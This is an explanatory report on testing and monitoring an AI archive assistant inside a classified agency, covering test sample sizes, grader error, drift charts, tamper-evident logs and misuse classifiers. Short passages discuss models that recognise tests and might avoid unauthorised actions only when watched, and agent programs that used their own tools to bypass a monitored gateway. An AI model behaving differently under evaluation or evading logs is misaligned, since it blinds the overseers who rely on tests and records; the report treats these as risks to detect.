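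None of these questions measures whether an analyst notices a wrong answer. To measure that, the agency would have to assign the task to some analysts with the assistant and others without it, then compare their finished work, much as DIU proposes.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the assistant was 90% correct at acceptance and the agency wants to detect a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction (a two-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.8416 below.

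If each run uses different questions, the number needed per run is

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.8416 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.90, p₂ is 0.85 and m is their average, 0.875. The top of the fraction comes to 1.714 and the bottom is 0.0025, so n is about 686.

Reusing the same questions removes much of the noise, because a hard question is equally hard both times. Only the answers that change matter. Let b be the share that turn from right to wrong and c the share that turn from wrong to right. Then

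n = [1.96 √(b + c) + 0.8416 √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

If 8% of answers turn wrong and 3% turn right, the net fall is again five points, and n is about 343. 

Put per hundred questions, eight go from right to wrong, three go from wrong to right, 82 stay right and seven stay wrong.

To compare two runs with McNemar's test, the team counts the answers that turned wrong and those that turned right, then divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. If 27 answers turned wrong and 10 turned right, the result is 17/√37, or about 2.8. A result above 1.96 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

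The saving depends on how consistently the assistant answers the same questions. If 12% of answers change from right to wrong and 7% change from wrong to right, the net fall is still five points, but the agency needs about 595 questions to detect it. The three repeat runs at acceptance show which case is closer. Even with enough questions, a single run will miss a five-point fall one time in five. With monthly runs, the agency should also expect a false alarm about once every three years.

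### When the grading model is wrong

Analysts cannot mark every answer by hand, so a second language model compares each answer with the key. This model has to run inside the customer's environment because the answers are raw data. In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants asked how human annotation should work alongside a model judge, and part of the answer comes from arithmetic.

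If the grading model accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, an assistant that answers 90% of questions correctly scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 86.5%. At 85% correct, it scores 82.25%. The five-point fall in accuracy therefore shows up as a 4.25-point fall in the score. To detect it, the agency would need about 1,145 different questions per run, compared with 686 if grading were perfect.

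Changing the grading model can distort the score more. If a new one accepts only 90% of correct answers, the score drops from 86.5% to 82% even though the assistant hasn't changed. The team can avoid this by keeping the old grading model for as long as possible. When the agency has to replace it, the team regrades the saved answers from the reference run with the new model to get a new baseline.

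Analysts mark all 350 reference answers themselves to learn the grading model's error rates. Only about 35 answers will be wrong, so the estimated error rate on wrong answers could be off by ten points either way. The team can narrow this margin to about four points by adding 165 answers deliberately spoiled with a changed date or name. But spoiled answers may be easier to catch than real mistakes, so analysts should keep marking a sample of new answers each month.

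### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A model with fixed weights does not learn from the questions it answers, so on an air-gapped network, leaked test questions matter mainly when the next model arrives. The vendor may have trained the new model on its own test questions, or on agency questions it received in a bug report. Since the agency divided its 700 questions at random into a monthly set and a sealed set, a new model should do about equally well on both. If it scores 95% on the monthly questions and 86% on the sealed ones, the monthly questions have probably leaked. With 350 questions in each set, the comparison reliably detects only gaps of seven or eight points or more, so a small leak could go unnoticed.

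Secrecy does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. The MYSTIC DEPOT solicitation requires benchmarks to have "gaming resistance". Some models do recognise tests, though Rao and colleagues only suspect that they behave differently in real use. It is hard to see why recognising a test would change how well a document assistant reads a table. The concern is greater for unauthorised actions, because a model that avoided them only during tests would pass.

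Questions with known answers can partly check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises the harness. The team asks the same questions in the harness and in live traffic, then applies McNemar's test to the two sets of answers. A difference could mean that the model recognised the harness, but heavy load or a restricted folder could also cause it, so someone has to read the tool logs. Finding no difference is reassuring only if the live questions look like real work, because the model could easily recognise a test made up of, for example, three hundred tidy questions sent from one account at two in the morning.

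Unlike most customers, the example agency holds the model's weights, so it can examine the model's internal activity. Inspect can record some of this activity for local models. But the weights alone may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The agency has no training data either, unless its contract provides some.

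### Which results can leave

Officials may classify even a bare score, so each kind of result needs a decision about whether it can leave the environment. More detailed results make it easier for the vendor to find a fault, but an outsider could also learn more from them.

| Result | Use to the vendor | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Knows that it should investigate | Whether the assistant is currently reliable, and from a series of dates, when that changed |
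| Overall score | Can judge how serious a fall is | How often analysts receive wrong answers |
| Scores by task, such as tables or long documents | Can narrow down the fault | What kinds of material the archive contains |
| Scores by subject | Can look for gaps in the model's knowledge | What the agency works on, and where its answers are weakest |

Scores by subject usually have the worst trade-off between disclosure and usefulness. They reveal the most, and with 350 questions spread over ten subjects, each score is based on 35 answers and has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Scores by task are similarly imprecise, but their labels reveal much less.

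Even a single score can reveal too much if the vendor chose the questions. Suppose the vendor writes a question that the system can answer correctly only if the archive mentions a certain company. The vendor could then infer from the score whether the company appears there. The agency should run the vendor's questions against documents the vendor supplied, and use its own archive only for questions it wrote itself.

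The harness could also leak information through the results, since it came from outside and writes them. A pass or fail can hide one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Ten subject scores, each out of 35, could hide about 52 bits, enough for a short code. The example agency therefore has an employee recount the results from the individual answers with a separate program. Every month, the agency releases the pass or fail and the overall score, rounded to a whole percentage point. It releases scores by task only when the vendor needs them to trace a fault, and it does not release scores by subject.

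## Detecting drift in daily use

The example agency's monthly test uses the same questions every time, so it cannot show that staff have begun to ask for something else. The agency has to measure live traffic to notice that change. The software for this can run entirely inside the protected environment.

### What can change while the weights stay fixed

The weights are only one of the things that determine an answer. The examples below are invented.

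| What changes | Example | Where it may show first |
|---|---|---|
| Users and tasks | A new office uses the assistant mainly for translation | Share of prompts by task |
| Retrieved documents | The archive takes in badly scanned cables | Share of garbled characters in the retrieved text |
| Prompts | An administrator adds "answer briefly" to the standing instructions | Length of answers |
| Tools | The search tool returns five documents instead of ten | Documents read per answer |
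| Compression | The agency installs a smaller copy of the model to save memory | Repeat of the full test |
| Hardware | Half the traffic moves to a new type of chip | Error rates by server |
| Serving code | An update cuts long documents in half | Amount of text that reaches the model |

Compression stores each weight with fewer bits. This changes the weights even though nobody has retrained the model, and staff may see the same name and version as before.

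Repeating the fixed test covers changes the agency makes itself, but what users ask can change without notice. The tests can also miss a fault in the serving code, as Anthropic found with its own service.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year.

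The first began on August 5, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic made it much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

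On August 25 Anthropic introduced a second fault by misconfiguring servers that use Google's TPU chips. Three models occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors in code. The problem lasted until September 2 for one of them.

The third fault came from new code for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word). Chips that shared this work calculated at different precision, so their results for the most probable token could differ, and the system could drop that token. Anthropic had worked around the problem since December 2024. In late August it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate fault in a fast approximate sorting operation. That operation sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same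 prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls then slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when engineers can read users' exchanges, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine the failures they needed to reproduce. Anthropic does not say how many days this added to the diagnosis, or how far the quality of answers fell.

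At the example agency, cleared reviewers can read the bad answers, but the engineers who understand the serving code mostly work for the vendor, so it helps if the logs record which server, chip type and software version produced each answer. Suppose the normal error rate was 4% and a fault ruined 0.8% of the assistant's answers, or 2,000 a week. The overall rate would rise only to about 4.8%, which is easy to miss. But if all 2,000 came from one server, comparing error rates between servers would make the fault obvious.

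### Simple counts

A weekly count of how often an algorithm runs is enough to detect some faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. For two of them, the weekly count fell to zero. In one case, technicians had changed the text label on a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in the technical architecture had cut off the images. Testing the algorithms' accuracy would not have revealed either fault, because the problem was that no images were reaching them.

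A third Mayo algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to finish. Each failure looked different to the staff who reported it. When the team pooled the cases for an annual review, it found that new scanners were producing larger images and thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. Without the algorithm's outline, specialists' median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

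The example agency can count prompts, empty searches, timeouts, answers without citations and characters in unexpected scripts. The last count is an easy way to catch a fault like Anthropic's Thai characters. But none of the counts would detect a fluent, well-cited answer that is wrong.

### Comparing this month's inputs with a reference

The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models, measures how far a set of shares has moved. If pᵢ is the share of prompts in category i now and qᵢ was the share in a reference month, then

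PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the agency's prompts were 50% searches for facts, 30% summaries, 15% drafting and 5% translation. This month, searches have fallen to 40% and translation has risen to 15%. Searches contribute −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, and translation contributes 0.10 × ln(3), or 0.110. The shares for summaries and drafting are unchanged and contribute nothing, so the index is 0.13.

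By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. On either scale, the agency's shift is minor, even though translation has tripled.

The rule also does not account for how much data went into the index. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites work showing that the index value expected from chance alone falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of categories. If an office sends 60 prompts a week and the agency sorts them into ten categories, chance alone will push the index above 0.28 about one week in twenty. For the whole agency's 250,000 prompts in four categories, the matching figure is below 0.0001. A fixed limit of 0.1 therefore causes frequent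 false alarms for the office and misses real changes across the agency. It is better to calculate a limit for each sample size and then judge separately whether a change is large enough to matter.

The index cannot detect changes within a category. If staff still ask for summaries 30% of the time but now want summaries of handwritten notes, it does not move. A test on text embeddings can pick this up. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a reference set of embeddings, x, with a recent set, y:

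MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here k measures the similarity of two embeddings, usually as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly k falls with distance. If the two sets come from the same kind of traffic, a recent prompt is about as similar to the reference prompts as to other recent ones, and the result is close to zero.

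To judge whether the distance is too large to be due to chance, the software pools the two sets, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this, say, 999 times. If b of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. The agency must keep the same embedding model throughout, because a new one would change the distances even if the prompts stayed the same. A significant result doesn't show what has changed, so someone still has to read prompts from both periods.

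### A changed input need not mean worse output

The best-known hospital study of drift, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients at a Canadian hospital group. The images were taken between 2016 and 2020, before and during the first wave of COVID-19. The team used a model to check each image for 14 findings. They compared 500 images from one 30-day window with 500 from a later one by applying maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compressed images combined with the model's outputs.

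The test detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, but the model's accuracy score hardly changed. The score was AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a patient with a finding above one without it, averaged over the findings. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance, because the patients can change while the score stays stable. The result also means that a drift alarm can be correct even when measured accuracy has not fallen. It doesn't settle whether patients were worse off, because the score covered only the 14 established findings and software had extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports.

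They then created artificial shifts by adding extra men to the later set. With 4,000 images in each set, the test became significant once the added men made up 40% of the later set. With 500 images, it never did. The example agency collects 4,000 prompts in under three hours, but an office that sends 50 a day would need 80 days.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a change was detectable but not harmful. The researchers altered the internal representation of each image in two public X-ray models, but only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to at least twelve decimal places. A drift test on the internal representations raised an alarm in all six of these trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

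The team also applied 30 ordinary distortions, such as blur, noise and rotation. The test on representations raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. The shift in average output probability best predicted a worse Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), but distance between representations best predicted two other measures of harm, so the ranking depends on the measure of harm. Neither model met the accuracy standard the team had set in advance for these images. This doesn't affect the demonstration with unchanged outputs, but hospitals should not assume the same alarm rates would apply to them.

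The reverse error, missing a real fault, is more worrying. All three of Anthropic's faults made outputs worse even when users asked the same things as before, so a monitor that tracked only prompts could have missed them all.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Some methods try to estimate accuracy directly from unlabelled outputs. The simplest gives each answer a probability cᵢ of being correct and averages the probabilities:

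estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct. The agency could train a small model on answers that its analysts have already graded. The model's inputs would be how closely each answer matches its cited passages and whether the assistant gives the same answer twice. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers normally score 0.98 and 200 score 0.88. The estimated accuracy is the average score, 96%. If bad scans raise the number of low-scoring answers to 400, the estimate falls to 94% before analysts have graded any of the new answers.

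If an update cuts every long document in half, the answers still match the passages the model received, so their scores stay high and the estimate stays at 96%. Badea and colleagues point out that such estimates fail when errors change but the signal does not, or vice versa. They also tried a learned error estimator, which performed weakly.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a different approach, which uses a group of additional models to indicate how much confidence to place in each result from a brain-bleed detector. At the agency, confidence scores for individual answers would be most useful for choosing extra answers to read. These must be left out of the official error rate because they are more likely than average to be wrong.

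### Grading a random sample

Human grading is slow, but it measures errors directly. Each week, the example agency draws 200 outputs at random and has analysts compare each one with the archived documents. An answer counts as an error if it makes a claim that the documents do not support. The monthly test also fails incomplete answers, so its normal error rate is 10%, compared with 4% here. Grading takes six minutes per output, or 20 hours a week.

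The sample has to reflect the current mix of traffic. Kore and colleagues warn that a sample with fixed quotas becomes misleading when the population changes. Suppose the assistant makes errors in 12% of translations and about 3.6% of everything else. When translation is 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 4%. If translation grows to 15%, the rate rises to 4.8%, although the assistant does each task as well as before. Graders who still drew 5% of their sample from translations would report 4%.

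Graders may also become stricter after a bad incident or more lenient when they are busy. The agency therefore slips 20 old answers into each week's pile, in addition to the 200, and checks whether they get the same grade as before.

A random sample is poor at finding rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, staff receive about 25 of them a week, but the graders will see one only about once a year. User complaints can reveal some of the failures that the sample misses, as they did at Anthropic. In medicine they are a weak substitute. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that people seldom report problems with medical devices, and suggests that radiologists regularly read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has passed as normal.

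### When to raise the alarm

If the true error rate is 4%, graders who check 200 answers a week will typically find about eight errors, but the number varies a lot by chance. When they find eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%, so one week's result is not enough to tell 4% from 6%.

The usual control chart, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single result lies more than three standard errors from normal. The standard error of the weekly count is √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 2.77 errors. The upper limit is 8 + 3 × 2.77 = 16.3, so the alarm goes off at 17 errors or more. If the error rate has risen to 6%, the binomial distribution gives a 9.5% chance of an alarm in any week, or an average wait of about 10.6 weeks. At the normal rate the chance is 0.30%, or one false alarm about every 330 weeks.

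A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week. The agency picks a reference value halfway between the normal eight errors and the 12 it would expect at 6%. If xₜ is this week's count, then

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 10)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds three standard errors, or 8.3. Since errors are whole numbers, S must reach at least 9. Suppose the graders find 12, 14, 9 and 15 errors in successive weeks. S is then 2, 6, 5 and 10, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week, even though no single week reached the Shewhart limit of 17.

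To work out the average wait, let L(s) be the expected number of weeks to an alarm when the sum stands at s. Then L(s) = 1 + Σ P(s→s′) L(s′), where s′ runs over the values from 0 to 8 and P(s→s′) is the chance of moving from s to s′ in a week. Solving the nine equations gives these results for a chart that starts at zero:

| Rule | Average weeks to detect a rise to 6% | Average weeks to a false alarm at 4% |
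|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 17 errors in one week | 10.6 | 330 |
| Alarm at 16 errors in one week | 6.7 | 143 |
| Cumulative sum, alarm at 9 | 5.0 | 250 |

The cumulative sum gives somewhat more false alarms than the 17-error rule, but that doesn't explain why it detects the rise sooner. If the agency lowers the weekly limit to 16 errors, it gets far more false alarms and still detects the rise later than with the cumulative sum. At a 6% error rate, staff receive 5,000 more wrong answers a week than usual, so detecting the rise 5.6 weeks sooner spares them about 28,000 wrong answers.

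A common shortcut for these calculations is Siegmund's approximation, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses. Here it would predict a false alarm only once every 386 weeks. The shortcut assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but counts of rare errors have a longer tail on the high side. Solving the equations or running a simulation is safer with counts this small.

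If the error rate jumped to 15%, either chart would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first week, so the choice between them hardly matters for a sudden collapse. Both would take much longer to detect a small rise. If a fault in 0.8% of answers raised the rate to 4.8%, the 17-error rule would take more than a year on average to raise an alarm, and the cumulative sum would still take months.

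A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the chart slower to detect a change and more likely to miss it. *KAISEN* (2026), which covers fairness checks for clinical risk models, tried three thresholds on 48 runs with a planted shift. With a threshold of four standard deviations, the chart detected the shift in 41 runs and raised a false alarm in 11. With a threshold of eight, it detected the shift in 38 and raised a false alarm in three. The average delay in runs where it detected the shift grew from about 1.5 monitoring periods to 2.9.

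### Monitoring without moving the data

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a British trial that came close to the arrangement the example agency needs. The researchers installed software at two National Health Service trusts to monitor two commercial products for reading chest X-rays. The software analysed the images on site and sent only aggregate results to a central dashboard. The trial simulated live use with old images, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, and results took an average of 20 seconds to appear.

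At the first trust, the software flagged 78 images as unusual, and about 90% of them had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. This is useful for quality control but is weaker evidence about drift, because the team set the threshold close to the level that the most unusual 10% of images exceed, so flagging nearly 9% of images was to be expected.

For each finding, the team also ran cumulative-sum charts on how often the product reported it, adjusted for patients' age and sex. These charts can be run without knowing the correct diagnoses and are designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. The team set each chart's limit to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. Four findings set off alarms across the two products. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the four may have done so by chance, because the team ran many charts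 without correcting for their number. They had no independent diagnoses to check against, and two team members work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

The trial also tracked how often X-ray readers agreed with the AI. At one trust, agreement stayed level over ten sessions. At the other, it rose from about 70% to about 83%, as estimated by the statistical model. The readers may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it. Distinguishing these explanations would require including cases the AI is known to get wrong.

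If the example agency ran 20 independent charts, each with a false alarm every 250 weeks on average, its staff would face one about every 12 weeks. A single weekly drift test that raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.05 gives false alarms much more often than one of these charts, an average of once every 20 weeks if the weekly results are independent. Comparing every week with the same reference sample makes them dependent. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that without independence, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/(2α) + 1/2 weeks, where α is the alarm level. For α = 0.05, that is 10.5 weeks. The agency should first decide how many false alarms its reviewers can investigate in a year, and then set the limits.

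At the second trust, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it, so they could report results on images and on the products' outputs for only one trust. The example agency keeps its logs for 180 days, which is enough to investigate most alarms. But under the same rule, it would delete its reference sample of prompts, which dates from acceptance, after six months and have nothing to compare new traffic with. The agency therefore needs a written exception for that sample.

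## Detecting misuse from inside

Suppose 25 of the example system's 250,000 weekly prompts are misuse (as before, all its figures are invented). Analysts grade only 200 answers each week, so they would almost always miss these prompts, as they miss other rare failures. To find and respond to the misuse, the agency needs a log that nobody can alter without detection, software that searches it, reviewers who are allowed to read what the software finds, and an office that can act on their reports.

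### A log that shows tampering

The person who misuses the assistant may be an administrator who can also delete the evidence. A hash chain makes such a deletion visible. For each new entry, the logging software calculates a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

hₜ = H(entryₜ, hₜ₋₁)

If someone changes or removes entry 500, the hash stored with entry 501 no longer matches. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working version in which a program recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

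An administrator with full control of the log could still change entry 500 and recalculate every hash after it. Kodathala (2026) notes in *aiAuthZ* that nobody can detect such a rewrite unless a copy of the latest hash is stored elsewhere. The example agency therefore prints the latest 64-character hash every evening and gives it to the inspector general's office. An older design, which *VCT* (2026) attributes to Schneier and Kelsey, also keeps replacing the secret key that authenticates new entries, so an intruder who breaks in on Thursday cannot forge Wednesday's entries.

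Chat logs are more complicated than ordinary logs because users edit their prompts, ask for a new answer or delete whole conversations. The agency's log has to keep the original version as well, even after the conversation disappears from the user's screen. The log also has a 180-day limit, but removing old entries would break the chain, so Kodathala's system clears an entry's encrypted content and keeps its row.

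An inspector may want to confirm that one exchange is in the log without reading the others. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, makes this possible with a small proof. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that the proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 kilobytes. At one event per prompt, the example system would take six years to record that many events.

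None of these techniques ensures that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its system protects the events it receives but cannot detect whether others never arrived. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their own file and web tools, the model used those tools and never went through the monitored gateway. The example agency should switch off any tool that bypasses the log and compare the number of logged prompts with a separate count from the model server. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as an open challenge. At the agency, the web page, the search tool and the model server keep separate records, so each request needs one identifier that appears in all three.

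### The monitoring that classified networks already have

American agencies already closely monitor staff on classified networks. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contain the main rules. Executive Order 13587 of October 2011 required agencies to set up insider threat programmes, and the minimum standards of 2012 require them to be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks. Employees sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring, and a network banner reminds them of it.

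*How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), a bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), lists five capabilities that Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems requires of monitoring software. The software must record keystrokes, the full content of applications such as email and chat, and images of the screen. It must also track documents after someone renames or moves them, and link all this data to a specific user. A 2016 version of the directive adds controls on administrators and other privileged users, but NITTF has not released it publicly. DCSA, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, says contractors with clearances must monitor their networks too. Unclassified government networks have no equivalent directive, according to Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*,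 so an agency that runs an assistant on one may have to build this monitoring itself.

The two kinds of record complement each other. If an analyst asks the assistant for a list of informants and prints the answer, the assistant's log holds the prompt and the retrieved documents, and the network's monitoring records the print job. But if the assistant searches the archive through its own account, the archive's log shows only the assistant. To make searches traceable to a specific user, the assistant has to pass on the user's identity with every search.

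The programmes also look for a different kind of wrongdoing. The national policy defines an insider threat as someone who may use authorised access to harm the security of the United States, for instance by spying or leaking information. An employee who looks up a former partner breaks the agency's rules, but software built to catch spies may not detect it. Unlawful searches that an office carries out on instructions would look even more ordinary.

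The minimum standards restrict the insider threat programme's records to staff who need them. These records can include polygraph reports and financial disclosures, which reviewers don't need to judge a prompt. In the example agency, the assistant's reviewers therefore form a separate team that refers cases to the programme.

Reviewers can themselves be a threat. Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025) describes the May 2025 arrest of an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own Insider Threat Division. Authorities accused him of trying to pass notes based on Top Secret material to someone he believed was a foreign agent. The queue of flagged prompts collects the agency's most sensitive questions, so the agency should log what reviewers read and have another team check the logs.

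### Building a classifier without sharing secrets

The vendor knows how to build classifiers but cannot see the agency's prompts. The agency can see the prompts, but its knowledge of what misuse looks like may be classified. Anthropic had a similar problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The NNSA could not share classified weapons knowledge, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. The two announced a joint solution in August 2025 (Salem, 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company*).

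NNSA staff first spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test cases, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

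The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt. These misses made up 3.8% of all the test prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Flagging none of 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%, which would mean more than 9,000 false alarms a week on the example system's traffic.

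Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic. Besides the harmless conversations about current events, it flagged test prompts from employees who were probing the model for weaknesses and did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic published no counts from this stage, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the live alarms were real. Anthropic planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because publications on nuclear threats can be dangerous.

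The example agency can use the same division of labour. It writes unclassified descriptions of misuse, the vendor builds a classifier from invented prompts, and the agency tests it on real exchanges inside its own environment. That test is an advantage over the nuclear project, in which the NNSA never saw real conversations. However, false alarms are likely to be a bigger problem for the agency, because an employee who misuses an archive assistant mostly types the same words as colleagues doing their jobs, while nuclear weapons have a distinctive vocabulary.

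### Why most alarms are false

Let p be the share of prompts that are misuse, s the share of misuse that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate prompts that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

In the example system, p is 25 in 250,000, or 0.0001. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate prompts. It then raises about 24 true alarms and 1,250 false ones a week, so about 2% of the alarms are real. Catching every case of misuse would leave that share at about 2%, while halving the false alarms would nearly double it. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 legitimate prompts.

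To reduce false alarms, a second stage uses a larger model to reread each flagged exchange together with the tool logs and drop the ones that look legitimate. The agency sets its threshold so that about 500 alarms a week remain, the number its agreement with the vendor provides for. If the second stage keeps 95% of the true alarms, about 23 of the 500 are real cases.

Commercial systems use a looser first stage, which flags more traffic but misses less misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, the first stage passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second stage. For the example system, that would be 25,000 exchanges a week, which is far too many for people to review but manageable for a model. A later version flagged 0.05% of real traffic,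 compared with 0.38% for the company's older system. The example agency would get 125 alarms a week at the newer rate and 950 at the older one, though its kinds of misuse are probably harder to recognise.

Google's design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it answers. Only exchanges with uncertain scores go to a separate language model. A probe takes very little compute to run, and the example agency could use one because it holds the model's weights.

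Grouping alarms by user helps most when a few people are responsible for most of the misuse. Suppose the agency has 10,000 staff, and in one week two of them send ten misuse prompts each and five others send one each. After both stages, the two heaviest misusers have about nine alarms each. If false alarms fell at random, some innocent employee would collect three or more in a week only about once every six weeks.

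| What reviewers read | Exchanges a week | Real misuse among them | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-stage alarms | 1,274 | 24 | 42 |
| Alarms left after the second stage | 500 | 23 | 17 |
| Only those from people with three or more | 19 | 18 | 0.6 |

Reviewers should start with the 19 alarms but also check the other 481, which contain four or five real cases. Those few could matter, because one request for a list of informants may do more harm than ten searches for a neighbour.

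A weekly count also misses an employee who sends one misuse prompt a week. Over 12 weeks, that person triggers about 11 alarms, but about 200 innocent people would also have three or more false alarms by then. If the agency raises the limit to six for the 12-week count, the expected number of innocent people above it falls to 0.3.

False alarms fall repeatedly on people whose jobs involve sensitive topics, such as an analyst who studies weapons smuggling and asks about weapons all day. Comparing each person with colleagues in the same job removes many of these false alarms, but it also hides misuse that a whole office takes part in.

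### From an alarm to a referral

In the example agency, a reviewer first reads the exchange with the user's name hidden and decides whether it needs explaining. If it does, a second reviewer looks at the tool logs, the user's other conversations and the case number that staff must enter before they search for a named person. A missing or unrelated case number leads to a referral within two working days.

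The national policy lists possible recipients, including counterintelligence, security, the inspector general and law enforcement. A suspected leak goes to counterintelligence, but a suspected abuse of the agency's powers should go to the inspector general, because counterintelligence staff may see the person who reported it as the problem. If the model acted without being asked, the case goes to the technical team. No reviewer may close a case about their own office.

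Reviewers will see about 21 false alarms for every real one, and may get used to dismissing alarms. The agency can find out how many real cases they miss only by planting artificial ones.

### What the text of an exchange cannot show

Suppose an agency analyst uploads a file of phone locations and asks which phones were near two addresses in May. Whether this is legal may depend on who owns the phones, how the agency obtained the file and what authority the analyst has, and the exchange may contain none of these facts.

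Even a reviewer who knew all three might be unable to decide. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bans "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance of Americans. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) explains that the government usually treats Americans' data in bulk purchases as incidental. For example, the US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military obtained the locations of nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds, and under that definition the analyst's question is not surveillance.

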